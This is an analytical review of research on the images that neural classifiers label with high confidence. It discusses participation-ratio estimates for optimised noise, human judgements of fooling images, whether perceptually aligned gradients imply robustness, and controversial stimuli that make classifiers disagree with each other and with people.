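Every search began with uniform noise, which varies equally in all directions. If the searches barely change the noise, the final images will have almost the same participation ratio as the noise, whatever the shape of the region they reached.

Chun and colleagues show how the number of samples affects the ratio. When every pixel is measured, their approximation becomes

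1/(estimated ratio) ≈ 1/N + 1/(true ratio),

where N is the number of samples. The true ratio for uniform noise is D, so the expected estimate is D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet.

By a rough calculation, the two-nearest-neighbour method would give an estimate of about 460 dimensions for plain CIFAR-sized noise and about 3,500 for ImageNet-sized noise. Squared distances from one CIFAR-sized noise image to others average 512, with a standard deviation of about 10. Among a million others, the nearest is typically at a squared distance of about 463, and the squared distance to the next is only about 2 greater. This small difference leads to the estimate of about 460.

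| Measure | Values per image | Plain noise, calculated for a million samples | Optimised noise, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3,072 | 3,063 | About 3,060 (ordinary network) |
| Participation ratio | 150,528 | 130,800 | Over 130,000 (ResNet-50), over 135,000 (CLIP) |
| Two-nearest-neighbour | 3,072 | About 460 | At least 500 (ordinary network) |
| Two-nearest-neighbour | 150,528 | About 3,500 | At least 3,450 (CLIP) |

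The reported values are close to those for noise that no classifier has influenced. CLIP's ratio is slightly higher than a million independent samples should give, whatever their distribution. The ratio may come from a larger sample (about 1.3 million would be enough) or from extrapolation.

Other measurements in the paper also suggest that the starting noise survives optimisation. For ordinary networks, the variances of the optimised "truck" images form a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) in every direction. Unlike photographs, the images have equal power at fine and coarse scales, and Salvatore and colleagues describe them as "effectively white noise".

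An ordinary network accepts noise after very little change, and the high ratio shows that its confident region contains images spread widely in almost every direction. If the region were confined to a flat 20-dimensional slice of image space, no search could produce samples with a ratio above 20. But the ratio doesn't measure how much of the space between those images belongs to the region, and it could be very different if the search started elsewhere. For example, images of a single solid colour vary in only three directions, one each for red, green and blue, so a search that started from them would probably give a far lower ratio for the same network.

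CLIP's ratio of 2,650 on small images is below 3,063, so the search must have changed the noise more for CLIP than for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

### Spread and volume

The participation ratio stays the same when a set shrinks by the same factor in every direction. A cube with sides half as long as the image cube's still has a ratio of 3,072, but contains only about one part in 10^925 of the image cube's volume.

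No image can get more than 90% confidence in two classes at once, so the regions that a classifier labels with that much confidence do not overlap. The regions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes therefore occupy at most a tenth of image space on average, and those for the 1,000 ImageNet classes at most a thousandth. Salvatore and colleagues write that a 3,060-dimensional region fills nearly all of image space, but this cannot be literally true of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, although their ratios are all high.

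Raw noise can measure the volume directly, at least for regions that are not too small to hit. Uniform noise is equally likely to land anywhere in the cube, so the volume of the region for "cat" is the share of raw noise images that the classifier labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. If none of a million noise images qualifies, the region probably occupies less than about three millionths of the cube. A region that small could still produce a ratio near 3,072 in the optimised test, so high confidence on optimised noise is weak evidence about volume.

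Measuring smaller regions requires a more sophisticated way to count. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method that physicists use to count the states of a system at each energy. The adapted method estimates how many of all possible images give a network each output value. It uses gradients to reach rare outputs and adjusts its sampling so that common outputs do not dominate. On a small test problem, its results matched a complete count.

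They applied the method to networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1 with a single logit, where a very negative value means high confidence in one of the digits. Most possible images had very negative logits, and the vast majority of these were unrecognisable. Even at the logits that real digits receive, unrecognisable images greatly outnumbered digits. This supports the claim that networks confidently label far more meaningless images than meaningful ones, using an estimate of their number instead of an inference from dimension. However, the experiment covers only two classes of simple images.

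### Short distances do not require a large region

The most reliable result for ordinary networks is the short distance from noise to images they label with high confidence. Each search finds an image above the confidence threshold, so the nearest such image is at most that far away, and a better search could only find a closer one.

In high dimensions, a network's confident region can lie close to most noise images without filling much of the cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews a property called concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any sufficiently large set. For uniform noise, standard bounds of this kind also cover very small sets. A region with a millionth of the cube's volume must lie within a distance of 1.9 of at least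 half of all noise images, and a region with only 10^−100 of the volume must lie within 8.5 of half of them. For comparison, two random noise images are typically 22.6 apart.

These bounds apply fully to uniform noise but not to photographs, which are concentrated in small parts of image space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared versions of the same photographs at different resolutions and found that each class's volume shrank exponentially as the number of pixels increased, which violates an assumption of most of these theories. Adversarial examples still became easier to make at higher resolutions, and forcing a particular wrong class required only slightly more change. The paper leaves open whether the main cause is the design of neural networks or the way geometry interacts with the data.

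Researchers have also measured short distances from real photographs to the decision boundary in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found the shortest change that altered each image's label. They then looked for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and continued in this way for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and stayed fairly short in most random directions between the ones they had found. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. Training method affected these distances much more than architecture or accuracy did. The study's boundaries are where the label changes, which can happen well below 90% confidence.

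### What the ranking of networks measures

The high ratio of ordinary networks is almost what plain noise would give. But the starting noise alone can't explain why robust networks have lower ratios, because the searches for all 18 networks started from the same kind of noise. The differences must come from the networks, the threshold or the search settings.

Samples with a participation ratio of 250 can still be mostly noise. If ten directions hold 20% of the variance in a set of CIFAR-sized samples, and static spread evenly over all 3,072 directions accounts for the rest, the ratio is only about 230, because a few strong directions have a large effect on the sum of squares. The paper's measurements are consistent with some noise remaining. The variances of robust networks' samples spread over a wider range than those of ordinary networks' samples, but don't include the many tiny values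 found in photographs. The main directions of variation are also hardly more similar to those of photographs than expected by chance.

The fixed threshold probably accounts for part of the ranking. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) also finds that robust networks are generally less confident than ordinary ones, so a search may need to change the noise more to reach 90%. That increases the distance and can lower the ratio. Repeating the comparison with each network's threshold set at its median confidence on real photographs would help separate the threshold's effect from other causes of the ranking.

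An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), used a method that depends less on the starting image. The researchers drew a random flat slice of image space through a training photograph from another class, then searched only within that slice for an image of the target class. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually meets a plane but misses another line. Similarly, the fewer dimensions a slice needs to meet the region that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class, the more dimensions that region must have.

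For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50% confidence for every class, which gives each class an effective dimension of over 3,000. Fort and colleagues report that the choice of starting images had no effect, so their evidence that ordinary networks' regions are high-dimensional does not rely on uniform noise. But in their theory, effective dimension depends on how wide the region looks from the starting image, so a large or nearby region counts as high-dimensional.

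Their ranking of networks was the opposite. Networks that were more accurate on noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs had higher-dimensional regions, as did wider networks and those trained on more images. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different thresholds and measures, and resistance to random corruption differs from resistance to adversarial attacks. But a low dimension is not a general sign of a better or more robust network.

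Balasubramanian and colleagues give another reason to doubt that adversarial training simply shrinks the confident region. They started from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moved it in small steps towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence and made a small correction to keep the confidence high. The final image looked almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still confidently labelled it "goose". Confidence usually stayed high all along the straight line between the goose photograph and the final image.

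This worked for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Robust networks also kept high confidence over much of the triangles formed by a source photograph and two such final images. A robust network's high-confidence region may therefore extend a long way between photographs but lie far from random noise, so a search that starts from noise would not find it.

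## What visible structure in the images does and does not show

When features of cars appear in optimised noise, as they did for JEM, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier is robust or that it recognises cars as people do. The argument has four steps:

1. The search was free to produce any image.
2. It produced an image that looks like a car.
3. The classifier's confidence in "car" therefore depends on features that people can see.
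4. The classifier is therefore robust to small changes, or it recognises cars in the way people do.

Later experiments bear on every step, and the last one has fared worst.

### Structure from the search method

A search over raw pixels can reach any valid image, but it reaches some more easily than others. Changing how the image is represented changes which images the search finds first.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used this to get recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP models. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS), writes a 224 × 224 image as a sum of components of different sizes:

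I = 1/2 + 1/2 · tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) ).

Each P_r is an image of r × r pixels, from a single colour (r = 1) up to full size (r = 224). "Resize" enlarges it to 224 × 224, and the tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent changes all the components at once to make the image match a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

Suppose the image has only two components, one of 1 × 1 and one of full size, and resizing copies the single value to all 50,176 pixels. If brightening any pixel raises the score slightly, these effects add up in the 1 × 1 component, and the whole image brightens about 50,000 times as fast as in a search over pixels. A fine checkerboard pattern does not gain this speed, because the effects of its light and dark squares cancel. The search therefore tends to produce large shapes long before it produces static.

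DAS also averages each gradient over 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and with random noise added. Fort and Whitaker found that neither the components nor these random changes alone produced a coherent picture. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding the random changes and using three CLIP models at once gave some structure, but the picture became coherent only with the components as well.

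Salvatore and colleagues had searched over raw pixels using a CLIP model with the same architecture, ViT-B/32, and all their images looked like noise. The recognisable volcano therefore depends on the search at least as much as on the model. It also doesn't show that CLIP is robust, since small, targeted pixel changes easily fool it.

However, the search method does not explain why the shapes form a volcano for one text and a Brazilian flag for another. DAS favours large shapes whatever the text, so the difference must come from CLIP, which must have learned something about how volcanoes look. Fort and Whitaker write that the images matching a text include both interpretable pictures and noise. The recognisable pictures show that visible features can raise the score, but such features are not necessary, since static can score equally high.

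A search over raw pixels is therefore the stricter test of whether a classifier requires visible features before it becomes confident, while DAS is better at revealing what a model has learned. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses DAS for this second purpose. It builds 448 × 448 images from components as small as 8 × 8, because unconstrained searches can exploit quirks of one model instead of recovering visual content.

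Comparing classifiers requires using the same search for all of them, including the same starting image, blurring and random changes. Even small additions to the search matter. For example, Kaur and colleagues computed the gradients of their smoothed classifiers by averaging gradients over noisy copies, so a search that does the same tests a smoothed version of the model. The ranking is still hard to interpret when every classifier gets the same search. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images, for no obvious reason.

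### Who decides that an image looks like a car

Researchers usually judge the images for themselves, already knowing the target class. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether other people could guess the label that a network had given to a fooling image. They used 48 of the regular, patterned pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved with CPPNs to fool AlexNet, and these made up most of their fooling images. About 200 people took part in each experiment.

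In the first experiment, people chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another image, and picked AlexNet's 74% of the time (chance was 50%). In later experiments, they chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, or among all 48 labels at once. One group was told nothing about a machine and answered the question "What is this?" with one of the 48 labels.

Zhou and Firestone also tested eight images that look like coloured television static. People saw a label such as "robin", five photographs of robins and all eight static images, and picked the static image that matched best. They chose the right one more often than chance for every label. A close look, though, revealed a small object in many of the static images, often near the centre.

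Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can often anticipate the label a network will give an image. They distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier's output cannot show that difference.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found that the mean share of matching answers showed much weaker agreement than the original results had suggested. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, anyone with at least two matches counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network.

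| Task | Chance | Mean agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Eight static images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |

None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments chose AlexNet's label for half or more of the images. For at least three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was different from AlexNet's. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, did show the labeled object.

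Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers that people could choose from. AlexNet classified one image, which contained a bright orange curve, as a volcano with over 99% confidence. People had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain such a curve. Across ten images with similarly difficult alternatives, people agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. Agreement rose to 49.8% when the alternatives were random. People had apparently used colours and simple shapes to rule out labels, without recognising the object.

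The choice of image mattered just as much. For each of ten classes, a separate group picked the most and the least convincing of five fooling images. AlexNet labeled both with equal confidence. New participants agreed with its labels far more often than chance on the most convincing images, and less often than chance on the least convincing ones.

A figure with a few selected examples doesn't show how often a classifier's images resemble the class they are labeled as. If 20% of the images labeled "car" look like cars, a researcher who picks the best of five has a 67% chance of getting one that does. The figure would look much the same if all of the classifier's "car" images looked like cars.

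In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static by starting from random pixels and following gradients, separately on AlexNet and on ResNet-18, another ImageNet classifier. People saw three of these images and picked the one that matched a given class. Their choices were at chance for both networks, and no single image did significantly better. These images are closer to the usual distal adversarials than the evolved images are, so the earlier result for static does not hold for gradient searches on ordinary classifiers.

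The same tests could show whether JEM's images look like cars. Raters would see a random sample of images from every classifier, mixed together, without knowing the target classes or which classifier each image came from. They would choose among all ten CIFAR-10 classes and "none of these". The choices should include "truck" because a dark shape with two wheels could be a car or a truck. The mean share of correct answers would measure how well the images resemble their target classes, and the answers for the baseline's images would show how often people see a car in noise.

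### Whether meaningful gradients make a classifier robust

If blind raters do recognise the class, this may tell us something about how well the network resists attacks on real photographs, because robust networks tend to give more recognisable results. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that try to reconstruct private training data from a model, and finds that the gradients of more robust models generally contain more recognisable structure. But robustness predicted the amount of leaked information considerably better than a measure of gradient alignment did, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

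Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training classifiers to have meaningful gradients without showing them any attacked images. Their loss is

L = L_CE + λ Σ_y [ 1 − cos( ∇z_y(x), g(x, y) ) ],

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, z_y is the logit for class y, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The target g(x, y) is a picture of how image x should change to look more like class y. The added term is smallest when the logit's gradient points in that direction. It does not depend on the gradient's length.

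The simplest targets point from the image towards an arbitrary photograph from the class, or towards the average of all photographs in the class. A more careful version uses a diffusion model to estimate the change that makes the image more probable as a member of class y, then subtracts the change that makes it more probable as an image of any kind.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks are from AutoAttack, with an L2 limit of 0.5 or an L∞ limit of 8/255.

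| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 | Robust accuracy, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one photograph | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training for meaningful gradients made the networks more robust, though it lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. It protected less well against L∞ attacks than L∞ adversarial training did. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version had a robust accuracy of 66% under L2 attacks, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. A larger λ made the changes more recognisable and the networks more robust.

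A linear classifier with two classes shows why the gradient's direction could matter. Let d be the distance between the average images of the two classes, and let the boundary pass halfway between them. If the gradient makes an angle θ with the line joining the averages, each average lies (d/2) · cos θ from the boundary. This distance is d/2 when the gradient points straight from one average to the other, and a tenth of that when cos θ is 0.1. Tanay and Griffin described this kind of tilted boundary. The calculation may not hold for a deep network, whose gradient can change within a short distance of a photograph.

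The experiment leaves some doubt about how much the meaning of the gradients matters. Ganz and colleagues had no accepted measure of that meaning, so they judged it by eye. Pointing the gradients towards a single photograph worked about as well as using the class average, although one photograph represents a class poorly. A useful control would train the gradients towards a fixed but meaningless pattern for each class. If robustness rose as much, the cause would be the constraint on the gradients rather than what they resemble.

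Gradients can also look meaningful for reasons unrelated to the classifier's decisions. Bojan and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. Softmax ignores any shift shared by all the logits, so an engineer could add the same function h(x) to each logit and choose h so that its gradient, ∇h, looks like a car. This would not affect a search that follows the gradient of the confidence, because ∇h cancels. Adding h would also not satisfy Ganz and colleagues' loss, which requires a different gradient for each class.

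### A classifier with recognisable images and little robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) hypothesised in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that if attacks on a model typically look interpretable to people, the model is also robust. To support this hypothesis, they built a classifier that receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It combines predictions from several of its layers using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer.

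In "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", images optimised from scratch resembled the target classes. The paper measured a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack for classifiers trained without adversarial training, close to the best classifiers of the time.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the published code and attacked it more carefully. They first tried a longer gradient attack. Then they made adversarial images using a version of the classifier with a simple average in place of CrossMax, and tested them on the original. They also averaged gradients over many random draws of the noise and shifts. Each row below adds to the attack in the row above it, starting from the 500-step attack.

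| Attack, L∞ limit of 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500-step gradient attack | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on the simplified version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, adjusted steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from masked gradients. The figures come from a corrected evaluation on 100 test images per dataset. Fort had found a bug in the first version that made the changes too large. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models behind Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best results because those models were not public.

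This is a clear counterexample to the hypothesis, and it also shows why image quality is a poor check for gradient masking. A search from a blank image can make large changes, so it can follow the broad rise in confidence towards a class even if confidence fluctuates sharply from one point to the next. An attack limited to 8/255 can make only small changes, so those fluctuations can leave it without useful gradients. The search can therefore produce a recognisable cat on a classifier where the attack fails.

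Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness. Their own attack made some small changes that were recognisable, such as dog features added to a cat, and others that were not. JEM also combines car features with low robust accuracy. Conversely, one of Salvatore and colleagues' networks had a robust accuracy of 43% but gave only unrecognisable images.

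These results are compatible with those of Ganz and colleagues. Training a classifier's gradients around photographs can improve its robustness on average, even though a recognisable image at the end of a long search does not guarantee that the classifier is robust to small changes to a photograph.

### Images that divide two classifiers

To test whether a classifier recognises objects as people do, researchers have to compare its answers with people's. Photographs are not very useful for this, since good classifiers and people mostly give the same answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore made images on which two classifiers disagree. For classifiers A and B and classes a and b, they raised

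min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

by gradient ascent from uniform noise. The score is high only if A confidently detects a and not b, while B confidently detects b and not a. Whatever people answer, at least one classifier must be wrong.

This improves on the usual noise test because both classifiers respond to the same image and people judge it without knowing the targets. Golan and colleagues also gave every class its own probability, so a classifier could label an image with several classes or none, as people could.

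For MNIST, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 real digits. When both classifiers had ordinary training, the images were usually meaningless to people. When ABS was paired with an ordinary or adversarially trained network, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and it was the one ABS had detected. ABS also predicted people's ratings best overall. An ordinary network trained on many non-digit images still detected digits in unrecognisable images.

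For CIFAR-10, 60 people rated the images, and the seven classifiers included JEM with 20 refinement steps per image. JEM predicted people's ratings best across all the images, followed by the two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial images alone, JEM did not differ significantly from those two networks. When JEM and one of these networks disagreed about an image, some images looked like JEM's class, some like the other network's, and some like neither.

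These results support the idea that classifiers with recognisable images are closer to human vision than ordinary classifiers are. They do not show that these classifiers match human vision, because every classifier in both experiments predicted people's answers significantly less well than other people's answers did.

### Robust classifiers against each other

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, including Golan, ran a harder test on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

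This time the search changed the 130 numbers that controlled BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, instead of changing pixels, so every picture contained something like an object. It looked for pictures that one classifier confidently labelled as, say, a lion and another as a race car. The search was evolutionary and used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The researchers made 1,008 such pictures from eight classes and all six pairs of classifiers. Ten people chose one of the two labels for each picture and reported how certain they were.

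| Answers compared with a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Classifier that the picture was made to divide from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four classifiers, on pictures made with other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, average | 67.3% |
| Another participant, average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | 85.0–86.8% |

The agreement of about 50% in the first row is weak evidence that the classifiers differ from people. The two classifiers give opposite answers, so a person who picks one of the labels always agrees with exactly one of them. The average over the four classifiers therefore has to be about 50%, however human-like they are. It is more informative that no classifier did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that if one of the four had matched human judgements, its agreement would have been about 86%, and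 the others would have had to be lower.

The 17 other classifiers give better evidence of a general gap between classifiers and people, because nobody had used them to make or select the pictures. They agreed with a typical participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. The pictures had still been chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, so the gap on everyday photographs is probably smaller. Among the 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants significantly more often.

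The pictures also show that an image can be recognisable and still get high confidence for the wrong class. The generator, not the classifier, supplied the visible structure here. People often agreed about what they saw while at least one classifier gave high confidence to a different class. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, each of the four classifiers matched it only about half the time.

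The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Golan and colleagues found that robust and generative classifiers were closer to people than ordinary classifiers were. Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers with each other and with people, and found a large remaining difference. Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, so it has little direct influence on where the border between "lion" and "race car" runs elsewhere. The 2026 study covers only L∞ training on ImageNet and includes no energy-based classifier, so we cannot tell from it how JEM or DAT would do.

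*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a classifier's robustness correlates only weakly with its average similarity to human vision across many benchmarks, although a few individual benchmarks predict robustness well. A classifier can be human-like in some ways but not others.

### What static shows about an ordinary classifier

When a search on an ordinary classifier produces static that the classifier labels "car" with 99% confidence, the result proves that the classifier can become confident without visible car features. It does not show what the classifier uses when it labels a photograph of a car, so it does not justify the opposite and equally common inference that the classifier must ignore the shapes of objects.

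In a hypothetical classifier, the lead for "car" over each other class is the sum of two parts. The first depends on a visible shape and is 5 for cars and −5 for everything else. The second is a weighted sum of all 3,072 pixel values, with weights that alternate between 0.05 and −0.05, so it almost cancels on photographs. For nearly every photograph, the shape therefore determines whether the label is "car". In static without the shape, the lead starts at about −5, but shifting each pixel value by about 0.06, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the lead to 4.4, which is enough for 90% confidence with ten classes.

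Gradient ascent would add more of the fine pattern than of the car shape, because the pattern can raise the lead by about 2.8 per unit of straight-line distance. If turning a non-car into a car takes a distance of 16, the shape raises the lead by only about 0.6 per unit. The gradient points toward the changes that raise confidence fastest, which may not be the features that vary between real photographs.

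In Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an ordinary VGG-16 network, first trained on ImageNet, predicted people's ratings of natural photographs better than any other classifier, including JEM and the adversarially trained networks. Yet people could not recognise any of the classes in the images that it and other ordinary networks classified differently. Its agreement with people on photographs does not prove that it used the same features as they did, since patterns people cannot see can also predict the class. To find out which features it used, researchers would have to alter the photographs, for instance by removing a car's wheels while keeping the fine texture, and measure how far the network's confidence falls.
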